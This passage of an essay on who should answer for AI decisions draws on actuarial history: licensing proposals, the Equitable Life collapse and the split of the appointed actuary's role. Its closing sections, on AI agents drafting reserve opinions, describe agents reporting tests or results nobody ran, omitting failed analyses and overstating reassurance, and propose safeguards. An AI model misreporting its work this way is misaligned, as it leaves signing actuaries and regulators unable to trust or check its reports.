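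- Duties. Architects would check the data, follow best practice, and oversee any substantial change to a system or to the setting in which an organisation uses it. These duties would override the employer's instructions.
- Protection. An employer that dismissed an architect for carrying out these duties could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. American appointed actuaries have less protection.
- Discipline. The professional regulator could bring proceedings against a careless architect, and a court could strike them off the register.
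- Insurance. Architects would have to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays for losses that a professional's mistakes cause to others.

NiFhaolain and colleagues searched an EU database to see which professions the law already treats this way. They found 229 regulated professions in Ireland, 69 of which must carry this insurance, and sorted the 69 by whether they affect people's health, safety or rights. AI can affect all three, but the "rights" group includes estate agents and letting agents, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI needs the same treatment as surgery.

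The proposal was to start with government contracts. If public bodies bought only systems that an architect had approved, companies would have a reason to hire architects before any general law required it. Governments could then compare AI projects with and without an architect to see whether the role reduced harm. The proposal needs that test because its main evidence is the long history of regulation in medicine, law and civil engineering, which shows that the arrangement lasts but not that it improves the work.

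### What AI development lacked in 2019

Part of the case for licensing is that voluntary promises are weak. By 2019, companies, governments and other groups had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacked. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, while AI developers had no equivalent of a patient and worked for companies whose main duty was to shareholders. Medicine also had centuries of argument about good conduct, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, malpractice law and licensing boards.

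The lack of penalties matters most for sign-off. Computing's professional societies could expel members who broke their codes of ethics, but those members could usually keep working because few countries required a licence to write software. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. Mittelstadt also warned against treating AI's ethical failures as individual ones, since employers always constrain what developers can do. The paper therefore supports only part of the case for a licensed signer.

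Checking AI systems, known as AI assurance, is now an occupation. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at more than 524 firms and about 12,500 workers. There are also more written standards, although people who use them doubt their value. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who audit AI, write standards or train auditors. One said a company could comply with parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount.

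Penalties have changed much less. Several organisations now train and certify AI auditors, but according to the UK government, none of the existing certificates came from a body approved by the national accreditation service. The government backed the idea of an AI assurance profession but said setting up a regulated body straight away "may be premature". Instead, it created a consortium led by BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year work as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information auditors need from clients.

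An auditor who breaks a voluntary code can keep working, so Mittelstadt's complaint about penalties still applies. The consortium also plans to consider whether the profession should use certification or registration, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. For supporters of a licensed signer, this choice matters most because a certificate shows that somebody has a skill, while removal from a register can end a career if the law reserves the work for people on it.

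The British plan starts with people who check AI, whereas Sharma and Mittelstadt had earlier proposed licensing those who build it. An auditor is closer than a developer to an appointed actuary, who judges a figure that somebody else has chosen.

### Licences that already exist

Other recent proposals build on professions that are already licensed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system doing professional work, such as drafting or giving advice, could be registered and tied to a registered individual who answers for it. The profession's insurance and disciplinary rules would cover the system's work. This would be much quicker than creating a new profession.

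It is less clear what the individual's signature would mean. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that a licence certifies the holder's judgement, and that licensing rules have no way to describe judgement that came from an AI system. One of its suggestions is a licence that makes the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

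Strict liability would avoid the need to agree on what careful work looks like. But it would make signers liable for bad luck, which actuaries are protected from, and it works only if signers can pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced systems, warns that auditors have far less money than those companies and could face liability out of proportion to their fees. It recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, which again requires agreement on what best practice is.

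Some American proposals would license organisations or AI systems rather than people. A discussion draft that members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026 would license independent organisations that verify AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal to license medical AI systems themselves, ideally under a new federal board. A regulator could withdraw a system's licence and take it out of use, but the system may lack the personal reason to be careful that fear of losing a licence gives a doctor.

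### Actuaries put themselves forward

If AI has no profession of its own, an existing one could supply the people who sign off on its decisions, and some actuaries think it should be theirs. In *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance* (2025), Bhattacharyya, a member of a British actuarial working party on AI ethics, argues that actuaries already manage long-term risk, test statistical models for errors and bias, and explain technical results to boards and regulators. They are also bound by a code of conduct. In the United States, Nibbelin's *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance* calls the actuary "the critical guardian of model integrity and governance".

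The argument's strongest point is that actuaries already have examinations, standards and disciplinary bodies, which an AI profession would take years to build. The argument is most convincing for AI that does actuarial work, such as pricing insurance or estimating claims. An actuary's training does not qualify them to judge whether a system can read X-rays, and Bhattacharyya accepts that actuaries need to learn more about AI. The profession's record is also mixed. The troubles of the insurer Equitable Life led to the Morris Review, an official inquiry into British actuaries.

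Actuaries would also gain from such a role. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries represents and regulates more than 34,000 of them. Its submission to a British financial regulator, *FCA: The Mills Review* (2026), predicts that AI will displace many jobs in financial services and create new ones in model governance, risk management and AI ethics. A rule requiring actuaries to approve AI systems would give its members some of that work.

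The submission does more than argue for its members' interests, though. It says that a firm remains accountable for its decisions whatever technology it uses, and expresses doubt that one senior manager could oversee every use of AI in an insurer. At the seminar that Nibbelin reported on, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, Jon Godfread, also placed ultimate responsibility on the company and its board.

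Engineers have a competing claim. The US National Society of Professional Engineers says that people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. Actuaries and engineers are probably each right about some systems, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single licence for all of AI.

### Is there a profession to license?

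Critics can argue that it is too early to license anyone because AI work has no settled body of knowledge. Medicine is organised around the human body, while AI can be used for almost anything. AI developers come from many disciplines, and Mittelstadt noted that often no single person understands a whole system. A licensed person who signed for such a system would then have a duty they could not carry out.

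There is also no agreed test of competence. Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought that AI auditors needed technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Several organisations wanted to set the standards themselves. One interviewee said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate could be out of date within a few years. The researchers also concluded that a team of specialists would be more effective than one generalist, which fits poorly with a system that relies on one person's signature.

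Some of these objections have reasonable answers. A team can do the work while one person signs, as happens with reserves, if the signer understands enough to judge it. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different specialisms, and doctors specialise too. An article in the Law Gazette answers the worry about varied backgrounds by pointing to UK financial services, where people with many different job titles and backgrounds work in one regulated industry.

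Supporters also reply that professions usually start work before they have standards. Sharma describes how accounting began informally, and how perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write. American doctors campaigned for compulsory licences to help raise standards. Supporters therefore see the lack of standards as a reason to create a profession, and think its first rules need only forbid the worst practices.

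Actuarial history gives this reply some support. British law relied on appointed actuaries while much of their professional discipline was still unwritten custom, and the current American standard for estimating unpaid claims came 27 years after the first states made reserve opinions compulsory. Actuaries had other guidance in the meantime, but the law required their signatures before there was a complete set of standards.

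But only the written standards came late. By the time the law required their signatures, actuaries already had professional societies, examinations and a shared set of methods. AI auditors have much less in common. Actuaries also learn from their mistakes eventually, because claims show whether the reserve was too low. Mittelstadt observed that AI developers may never see the effects of their choices. A bank can find out whether the borrowers its AI system approved repaid their loans, but an employer does not find out how well the applicants its system rejected would have done the job. Early licensing therefore makes more sense for systems whose errors come to light, because signers can improve their standards as they go.

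### Protecting incumbents

Licensing can also protect the people who already have licences. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma acknowledges that some of the rules are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Professionals who control their own licensing board can keep newcomers out and go easy on colleagues. State medical boards also lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly.

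Sharma proposes a well-funded federal board on which practising engineers do not have a majority, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards. Sharma also argues that licensing individuals would entrench large AI companies less than licensing the companies would, because engineers can take their licences with them and start competitors.

A new company would have to hire a licensed signer and pay for insurance, and NiFhaolain and colleagues concede that technology companies may see the architect they propose as a costly overhead. The cost would be trivial for Google but could be serious for a company with ten employees. Limiting the requirement to high-risk systems would help, but start-ups that build medical or safety tools would still have to pay.

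Sharma argues that the evidence against licensing in general is too weak to justify abandoning it. The evidence that licensing improves work is not much stronger. American medicine adopted licences, longer courses and laboratory science in the same period, so its history cannot show how much of the improvement came from the licence.

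## The case for making the board and the firm answer

Some people argue that an organisation should answer, through its board of directors, for what its AI system does, because it chose the system, benefits from it and can switch it off. They worry that a licensed signer lets everyone else stop thinking. Suppose a director of the hospital that uses AI to send emergency patients home hears that the system makes mistakes with people over eighty. If a licensed person has already signed a statement that the system is safe, the director can treat the question as closed.

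The best evidence for this worry comes from British life insurance. For thirty years the law relied on one named actuary in each company. The regulator abolished the arrangement in December 2004, mainly because it thought boards had relied on the actuary instead of forming their own view.

### One actuary at the centre

Parliament passed the law creating the appointed actuary system in 1973, after several insurers had failed, and the system took effect in 1974. Alan Twigg of the accounting firm KPMG, writing in International Section News (2004), described how one actuary took personal responsibility for certifying each year what a life insurer owed. The actuary also had to keep the board informed about the company's finances, protect what policyholders could reasonably expect to receive, and alert the regulator to serious trouble.

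This suited governments that wanted to regulate lightly. According to a Treasury statement in Hansard (2004), the record of debates in Parliament, ministers decided in 1973 that officials would protect policyholders' expectations only by reacting to what they found in insurers' annual returns. This kept the officials' workload down. In 1988 officials proposed updating the rules, but the minister did not consider it a priority. The actuarial profession also resisted detailed rules, so the appointed actuary's own judgement usually settled the matter.

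Unlike an American appointed actuary, the British one was responsible for calculating the liabilities as well as certifying them, so the signer was in effect checking their own work.

### What Equitable Life promised

Equitable Life, founded in 1762, was the first insurer to call its mathematician an "actuary". In 2000 it had about 1.5 million policyholders and £34 billion in funds (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016, *Equitable Life U.K*). It was a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and people called it "the Society".

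Most customers had "with-profits" pension policies. They paid in during their working lives, and each year the Society added a bonus that it could not take back. At retirement it added a terminal bonus, which was not guaranteed. Customers then typically used the whole fund to buy an annuity, which paid an income for life.

Policies sold between 1957 and 1988 also guaranteed the annuity rate, typically £10 a year for every £100 in the fund. The Society charged nothing for this guarantee, and customers could pay in more later at the same rate. The guarantee cost the Society nothing while market rates were higher, but late in 1993 they fell below the guaranteed rate.

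The Society responded by cutting the terminal bonus of anyone who used the guaranteed rate, so that they were generally no better off than at the market rate. Christopher Headdon, who became appointed actuary in 1997, explained the policy to directors with an example that appears in the Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*. In his example, a customer has a £100,000 fund, including a £20,000 terminal bonus, and a guaranteed rate of 10%. The last column below shows the income if the Society had applied the guaranteed rate to the whole fund.

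| Market annuity rate | Yearly income the Society paid | Yearly income with the guarantee on the whole fund |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 7.5% | £8,000 | £10,000 |

At a market rate of 9%, the Society cut the terminal bonus to £10,000, leaving £90,000 in total. The customer received 10% of that, or £9,000, the same as they could have had without a guarantee. At 7.5%, the Society removed the whole terminal bonus, and the customer received 10% of the other £80,000.

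Headdon argued that this was fair, because customers without guarantees would otherwise have to pay for those who had them. But the Society's annual statements had shown customers the value of the full fund, including terminal bonus.

The Society funded a test case against Alan Hyman, a policyholder, and won in the High Court. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and on 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, also ruled against the Society. According to the Law Gazette, the judges reasoned that a guaranteed rate was obviously meant to protect customers if market rates fell, so directors could not use their discretion over bonuses to take that protection away.

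### Why £1.5 billion was too much

The ruling added about £1.5 billion to what the Society owed. The Society could not find a buyer and stopped selling policies in December 2000. The following July it cut the value of its with-profits policies.

Lord Penrose, the Scottish judge who led the official inquiry, did not accept that the court case alone explained the collapse (*Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry*, 2004). The extracts in Hansard include the remark that, on the face of it, such claims "should not have brought down a Society with funds of £32 billion". The ruling cost less than 5% of the fund.

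The deeper problem was that the Society had been paying out more than it earned. Suppose ten people have policies with £100 of assets behind each, but their insurer tells them each policy is worth £110. Five retire and take £550 out of the £1,000 fund. That leaves £450 for the other five, or £90 each, and they still believe they have £110.

Roy Ranson, who became appointed actuary in 1982, knew that the Society was doing this. Teresa Hunter's report in *Scotland on Sunday* on the later disciplinary case quotes a 1989 memo in which Ranson supported a return of 20% for policyholders. He expected this to leave policies worth about £200 million more than the assets behind them, but did not want to hurt the Society's competitive position. A year later the Society's investments lost about 10%, but he still added another 12% to policies. Penrose calculated that by the end of 2000 the fund had lost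 £1.8 billion to customers who left with more than their share.

Headdon disagreed with Penrose, telling the BBC that the Lords had found a guarantee "that no-one previously had thought was there" (quoted in Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*). The Society's new management also disputed that past bonuses explained the 2001 cuts. Headdon's view of the law had some support, since a High Court judge had agreed with the Society. But an insurer with a healthy surplus can lose a court case and keep trading, and the accounts that Ranson and Headdon certified had hidden how little surplus there was. In its regulatory return for 1997, the Society set aside nothing for the guarantees.

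### What reached the board

From 1991 to 1997, Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary, so he had a duty to tell the board about risks he had taken himself.

Penrose found that Ranson had not told directors how the Society was recovering the cost of the guarantees from terminal bonuses, or what risks this created for customers without guarantees. Until the autumn of 1997 the board's understanding of the problem was "at best limited". Baranoff and O'Brien note that from the early 1980s none of the non-executive directors (part-time directors meant to supervise management) had relevant experience of life insurance. Penrose concluded that they depended so completely on Ranson that they could hardly influence the actuarial side of the business. A disciplinary tribunal later found that the directors "thought they were directors of a fine, secure insurance company".

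In November 1993 Andrew Soundy, an actuary at the company, wrote to warn Ranson that people might think the new bonus policy underhand. He proposed that only the customers with guarantees should bear the extra cost. Ranson and Headdon met him and rejected the idea. Because Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary, Soundy had already reached the top of both the management and actuarial chains of command.

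The directors did have some information, however. From the end of 1993 they approved a yearly bonus statement that included the special calculation. On 9 September 1998 Headdon told them that honouring the guarantees on customers' full funds could cost up to about £1.5 billion, but that he expected to reserve only about £100 million. He also said the current policy was what the Society had always intended. The directors therefore had the right figure almost two years before the Lords' ruling, but they heard it from the man defending the policy, who gave them reasons to ignore it, and they had no second expert to ask.

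Penrose blamed the Society first, calling it "the author of its own misfortunes". Supporters of board responsibility conclude that directors could meet for years without forming a view on the company's largest promises, because the law had given that job to someone else.

### Regulators who relied on the same person

Officials approved Ranson's double role in June 1991. According to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, found that the officials should have made him give up the actuary's post. For the next six years, they never considered using their powers to end the arrangement.

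The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) explains why this mattered. The appointed actuary was supposed to be the regulators' whistle-blower, but Ranson could hardly report himself. The regulators relied too much on information from one person and failed in their duty to check the Society's finances. The Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, made ten findings of maladministration against the government bodies involved.

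Penrose and Abraham disagreed about what had gone wrong with regulation. Penrose thought the main problem was an out-of-date system, and that the failures of the officials who applied it were secondary. Abraham thought the system had given regulators strong powers that they didn't use. The two also disagreed about what the regulators could have known. Penrose found that the Society had not properly disclosed the nature and extent of its guarantees, while Abraham found full disclosure in its earlier annual returns.

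If Abraham was right, the information was in the files and nobody acted on it. That would count against any scheme that relies on a signed statement, whoever signs it. It would also count against board responsibility, since a firm has less reason to be careful if its regulator does not read its filings.

### The side letter

When Ranson retired in 1997, the Society split his jobs between Alan Nash, who became chief executive, and Headdon, who became appointed actuary. The clearest case of concealment from the regulator came after the split.

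By late 1998 the regulators were insisting on a proper reserve for the guarantees. To offset part of it, the Society bought reinsurance from an Irish company, and the resulting treaty was worth roughly £800 million in its accounts. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2004), a decision by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, sets out what followed:

1. An early draft let the reinsurer cancel once certain claims reached £100 million. The Society objected that it would then get little benefit in its accounts, so the two companies agreed that the treaty would provide only for renegotiation at that point.
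2. They also agreed to record in a separate letter that they would cancel the treaty if renegotiation failed.
3. On 28 January 1999 the regulators asked Headdon about the £100 million limit. He replied that reaching it would not be grounds for cancellation, and did not mention the letter.
4. On 31 March he signed the annual return, which valued the treaty at £793 million. He signed the letter the next day.

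The FSA concluded that Headdon had deliberately kept the letter from the regulators. The letter was not meant to be legally binding, but Penrose reported that the regulators would have given the treaty less weight if they had known about it. Abraham later said the arrangement had no economic substance and criticised the regulators for allowing it.

At the end of 2000, the Society reported that it was £411 million above its minimum capital requirement. Without the £808 million of credit for the reinsurance treaty, it would have been about £400 million below. The actuary who signed that year's return did not know about the letter. A qualified person can therefore sign honestly and still be badly wrong if a predecessor has hidden one document.

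### What happened to the actuaries

The profession brought charges against four of its members in August 2004, according to Professional Adviser's *Guilty Equitable directors avoid misconduct fines*. The tribunal heard the case more than two years later and announced the results in March 2007.

| Actuary | Position at Equitable Life | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barry Sherlock | Chief executive from 1972 | Case dropped |
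| Roy Ranson | Appointed actuary 1982–97, chief executive 1991–97 | Expelled |
| Alan Nash | Chief executive 1997–2000 | Admonished over a misleading letter to policyholders |
| Christopher Headdon | Appointed actuary 1997–2001, chief executive from December 2000 | Admonished on two charges, cleared of failing to blow the whistle |

None of them had to pay a fine. The tribunal said it would have suspended Headdon's right to practise for three years, but the FSA had already barred him from senior posts until 2010.

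Ranson was only the third member the profession had expelled in about twenty years. But he was in his mid-seventies and had retired a decade earlier, so Farrow (2007), in *Is the end in sight for Equitable Lifers*, called the penalty "nothing more than academic". Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action* reports that the FSA had decided not to investigate him because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City again.

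The actuaries who checked the Society from outside faced no penalty either. The Independent's *No further action to be taken against Equitable Life actuaries* reports that a disciplinary board closed its investigations into the regulators' actuarial advisers and an actuary at Ernst & Young, the Society's auditors. The board saw no realistic prospect of a finding against them.

### The Morris Review

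When the government published Penrose's report, it asked the economist Derek Morris to review the whole actuarial profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) describes most actuaries as dedicated and skilled, but finds three weaknesses in how the profession regulated itself. Its standards were weak, ambiguous or too narrow, and people suspected that commercial interests had influenced them. Nobody actively checked whether members followed the standards. The profession was also inward-looking and slow to modernise.

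Morris also described an "understanding gap" between actuaries and the people who used their advice. Many users admitted they did not examine the advice or have anyone else examine it, because they trusted their actuary. Clients put fewer than 10% of actuarial contracts out to tender in any year, partly because they found it hard to judge the quality of the work. Equitable Life's directors were therefore an extreme example of a common problem.

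He considered leaving the profession to regulate itself, but this was unlikely to restore public confidence. He also considered creating a state regulator for actuaries, but this seemed too expensive for a profession with 4,500 fully qualified practising members. He recommended that the profession continue to run its own affairs under the oversight of the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants. The Council would also set technical standards through a new board.

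Morris wanted actuaries to keep their legal roles. He thought valuing promises decades ahead was too important to open to others yet, though he saw no reason for a permanent monopoly. He also suggested training non-executive directors to question actuaries, and asked for a standard on how actuaries should explain their advice.

### Who decides, advises and checks

By the time Morris reported, the FSA had already replaced the appointed actuary. The new system split one person's job among several people.

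| Task | Before December 2004 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility for the liabilities | Appointed actuary | The board |
| Advise on the calculation | Appointed actuary | Actuarial function holder |
| Advise on bonuses for with-profits customers | Appointed actuary | With-profits actuary |
| Check the actuarial figures for the auditor | Outside the scope of the audit | Reviewing actuary |
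| Oversee the profession | The profession | Financial Reporting Council, on Morris's recommendation |

The FSA also moved key decisions about investments and bonuses in with-profits funds to the board. Insurers had to publish the principles they used to set bonuses, and the with-profits actuary had to report to customers on whether the company followed them.

Twigg expected little change in daily work, because the old appointed actuary would probably become the new function holder. But directors could no longer say that the liabilities were the actuary's responsibility. The reviewing actuary, who worked for the auditor, also gave them a second opinion from outside management.

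The profession objected that the change could leave policyholders less protected, because directors might not know enough to do their new job. Equitable Life gave it good reason to worry, since the board there could not question Ranson, and legal responsibility alone would not have enabled it to.

### Was the single signer the problem?

Defenders of a named signer can argue that the British failure at Equitable Life lay in the arrangements around the signature rather than in the use of a named signer. Britain let the signer run the company, gave that person few written standards, and then did not check the work. American appointed actuaries have detailed standards, and regulators see their estimate next to management's figure.

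The double role certainly did damage, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ranson began withholding information from the board in the 1980s, when Sherlock was still chief executive, and Headdon hid the side letter when Nash was. Separating the jobs is a sensible minimum, but an actuary who is only an employee can still hide information from the board and the regulator.

Concealment is a problem for both sides of the argument. Had directors been legally responsible for the liabilities in 1995, they would still have received the same reassuring papers from Ranson. A second actuary, the most convincing part of the 2004 reform, might have helped, but actuaries were already advising the regulators and working on the audits. Hunter suggested that the tribunal may have cleared Headdon of failing to blow the whistle partly because much of the industry knew about Ranson's methods and no other senior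 actuary had complained. According to International Section News (2005), Penrose accused the profession of being unwilling to challenge its own members. A second expert adds little if both experts share the same habits and are reluctant to criticise each other.

Ranson also may not have been the domineering figure Penrose described. *Plotting the failure of the Equitable Life*, an academic paper on how the inquiry told the story, compares that portrait to Robert Maxwell, the publisher who plundered his companies' pension funds. As an alternative, it suggests Mr Micawber, the Dickens character who always expects his money troubles to solve themselves. If Ranson was an optimist, the case for outside challenge is stronger, because rules against dishonesty don't stop a sincere expert who is wrong, and directors who trust such an expert will notice nothing unusual.

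### When the firm pays

Holding a firm responsible can leave its customers bearing the cost. Equitable Life had no shareholders, so its customers paid for its mistakes. In 2001 it cut the value of their policies, and customers with guarantees later gave up those guarantees in exchange for a 17.5% increase in their benefits.

Taxpayers also paid. Abraham had recommended compensation because of the regulators' failures, and Parliament provided for it in 2010. Some pensioners were to receive full compensation, but most other customers shared £775 million, which covered 22.4% of their losses.

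The Society also tried to make individuals pay. It sued its auditors and former directors for negligence, then dropped the cases one at a time. Tait (2005), in *Equitable drops action against Ranson*, reported that the Society settled with Ranson while still pursuing seven former non-executives. Its case against them was that they had failed to supervise Ranson. The Society abandoned the remaining cases by the end of that year and paid its legal costs from the policyholders' fund.

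Shareholders in ordinary companies lose money first, so they have a reason to watch the board. That was not enough for British banks in 2008, when the state had to rescue several of them. The banks had never had appointed actuaries, so their boards were already responsible for judging the risks. In *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, Kay (2008) asked whether the regulators of RBS and HBOS had failed in the same way as Equitable Life's, and how far taxpayers' liability should extend. Kay thought regulators needed to be competent and able to withstand abuse, political pressure and threats of legal action.

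Penrose wanted directors, including non-executives, to accept "personal responsibility" for how life insurers behaved, as quoted in The Independent. Unlike making the company pay, this approach still holds named people responsible, but they are the people who make the decisions.

### The rules today

European law now gives the board the final responsibility and requires it to have expert help. Under Solvency II, which took effect in 2016, an insurer's actuarial function has to:

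- coordinate the calculation of the reserves, and make sure that the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate
- assess whether the data is good enough
- compare earlier estimates with what claims actually cost
- tell the board how reliable and adequate the calculation is
- give an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy and its reinsurance.

The last duty would have covered Equitable Life's Irish treaty. People who carry out the function must know actuarial and financial mathematics and have relevant experience, but the directive does not require them to belong to a professional body. Their advice does not bind the board.

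The UK kept most of this structure after it left the EU, and makes one person, the Chief Actuary, responsible for an insurer's actuarial function. The Chief Actuary needs the regulator's approval before taking the job. Since December 2018 the post has come under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives of financial firms answer for defined areas of the business. If the company breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime also covers the chair and the chief executive.

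Britain therefore made the board responsible for the decision, kept a named expert to advise it, and made several executives accountable for their own areas. Today, an insurer's Chief Actuary can be held to account for poor advice, but the Chief Actuary's approval does not relieve directors of their own duty.

A hospital could copy this arrangement for its AI system. The board would decide whether to use the system and record why. A named specialist would advise the board, and a second specialist, whom the first could not dismiss, would examine the tests and report directly to the board. A junior doctor who noticed the mistakes with patients over eighty could then tell someone other than the specialist who had recommended the system.

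The weak point would be the advice available to boards. Equitable Life's directors could at least have hired another actuary, from an established profession with an agreed way of calculating what the Society owed. A hospital board that wanted a second opinion on an AI system would have to choose among advisers with no shared qualification, and it might judge them no better than Equitable Life's directors judged Ranson.

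## The case that a signature on AI work becomes a formality

Licensing and board responsibility both depend on someone who can judge the quality of an AI system's work. On the third view, people will keep signing but gradually stop making that judgement. Because an AI agent's reports are usually right and always well written, the signer checks them a little less each year and ends up approving work they have barely read.

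*Who Signs the Opinion?*, a July 2026 preprint comparing the law on actuarial opinions in several countries, makes this argument about reserves. Its main claim is that a signature is more likely to become a formality as AI improves. Reviewers become more careful after a visible mistake, but they check less after a long run of good reports. Psychologists call this decline in checking automation complacency.

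### What the reliance rules take for granted

The argument starts from the rules on when actuaries can rely on other people's work. The International Actuarial Association, to which national actuarial bodies belong, publishes a model for these rules, *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2018). It allows actuaries to rely on someone else's work if they consider that reasonable and disclose it. They take responsibility for the work unless the rules permit a disclaimer and they make one.

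According to the preprint, rules like these assume three things about the helper, and AI agents fail on all of them:

- The helper can answer questions. A junior analyst who chose a development factor of 1.5 can explain why, and the explanation bears some relation to how they chose it. A language model can also produce an explanation, but experiments have found that it may leave out whatever actually drove the answer.
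- The helper makes recognisable mistakes. Reviewers look for arithmetic slips and over-optimistic assumptions because they had the same training as the analyst. An AI agent may instead describe a test that nobody ran.
- The helper shares the signer's duties. An analyst who belongs to a professional body can lose their career for hiding a problem. An agent has no career, and any caution it shows is a product of its design.

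Good writing makes a signature on AI work more likely to become a formality. Reviewers naturally ask whether a report reads like the work of someone who knows what they are doing. This is a fair test of a person, because people who explain a judgement well can usually make a good one. But it tells the reviewer little about an AI agent, which can write equally well about a sound analysis and a bad one.

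The contrast with people is somewhat overstated, however. Christopher Headdon, Equitable Life's appointed actuary, belonged to a profession with a code of conduct, and regulators could question him, but when they did, he left out the side letter. People also invent reasons for decisions after they have made them. The assumption about shared duties holds up best, because the profession and the regulator could punish Headdon, and other actuaries could see that they had. A penalty would not deter an AI agent, though its developer can retrain it.

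### When the agent picks the factor

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example now uses an AI agent to read the payment records, pick the factor of 1.5, calculate the estimate of 94.5 and write the report for the appointed actuary to sign. The preprint proposes three conditions, all of which the work must meet for such a signature to mean anything.

Ordinary computer code has to produce every figure from identified data, so that another person can run the code and get exactly the same result. A language model might write "94.5" without running any code and be correct, but nobody could check how it got that number.

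The actuary must be able to trace each judgement to where it entered the work, which could be an instruction, a setting, a feature of the data or a decision in the agent's log. In the example, the actuary should be able to find and judge three of the agent's choices. The agent used the development method instead of the one based on premiums, which would have given 85.5, combined two years of payments to get 1.5, and assumed that the insurer had finished paying year 1 claims.

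The agent's own explanation does not count as evidence under this condition. Suppose the agent writes in its report that it chose 1.5 because payments grew at a stable rate. Payments did grow by a factor of 1.5 in both years, but the log may show that the agent never compared the two years. In that case, the agent might have written the same explanation for erratic data.

The actuary must also be able to contest the work before it goes out. If the actuary prefers a factor of 1.6, the estimate has to rise to 107.7, and every figure and sentence that depends on it has to change. The actuary needs the time and skill to make these changes, not only an edit button. An agent that finishes in minutes what used to take weeks creates pressure to review its work just as fast.

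The choice of the lowest acceptable factor may matter more than the choice behind the 94.5. Management's reserve of 85 is reasonable if that factor is 1.4 but inadequate if it is 1.45. If the agent also proposes the range of acceptable factors, it has in effect chosen the opinion, and an actuary who checked the 94.5 thoroughly could still miss this.

### Five levels of delegation

Arguments about AI in actuarial work often go wrong because people have different amounts of delegation in mind. The preprint therefore defines five levels of delegation, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

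| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| 0. Computational assistance | The actuary picks 1.5 and a spreadsheet does the arithmetic |
| 1. Drafting assistance | The actuary picks 1.5 and an AI system drafts the paragraph about it |
| 2. Supervised analysis | The agent proposes 1.5 and waits for the actuary to accept or change it |
| 3. Reviewed autonomy | The agent picks 1.5 and finishes the report, which the actuary reviews before signing |
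| 4. Delegated authority | The 94.5 goes into a regulatory filing without anyone reviewing it |

The author considers Level 4 incompatible with a signed opinion on any amount that matters, because the signer would be vouching for work nobody had reviewed. The author expects disciplinary tribunals to treat this more severely than a careless review, as they do with auditors who sign without doing the audit. Level 3 is acceptable only if the work meets all three conditions.

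Firms may not know which level they are at. An insurer could believe it is at Level 2 because its system asks the actuary to approve every decision. But an actuary who has an hour to approve 200 decisions has 18 seconds for each, and will approve most without properly reviewing them. The preprint suggests comparing the number of decisions with the time available for review, which a regulator could do without understanding the AI system.

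The pressure to move up the levels is strongest where actuaries are scarce. Many African markets have few qualified actuaries for the number of insurers, and new laws require more valuations. With a Level 3 agent, one actuary could serve insurers that would otherwise go without, and it would be tempting to let the agent file the results as well. The author argues that these countries have the least spare capacity to catch hidden errors, and should make the three conditions a licensing requirement from the start.

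### Keeping the arithmetic away from the language model

The preprint's main design rule is that the language model should never calculate a number that matters. The model can decide which analyses to run, suggest factors and draft the text. Conventional, tested code does the calculations, and the software inserts the results into the report, so the model can't introduce errors by reproducing them.

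Once someone has tested the code properly, the actuary does not need to check the arithmetic every time, but still has to review the agent's choices in every session, because a language model may suggest 1.5 in one session and 1.45 in the next. Running the model again cannot show which is right.

The software around the model can also guard against three mistakes that the author has seen while developing such systems:

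- The report may describe results that nobody calculated, such as how claims develop after the third year, when the example's data stops. The software can block any statement that does not match a calculated result.
- The agent may drop an analysis that failed. If it could not find the premium figures, for example, it might leave out the comparison that gave 85.5. The software can require a list of every analysis the agent attempted, with the outcome.
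- The summary may be too reassuring. An agent might call the reserve of 85 "comfortably reasonable" when it is only 3.7 above the bottom of the range. The software can tie such words to fixed numerical limits.

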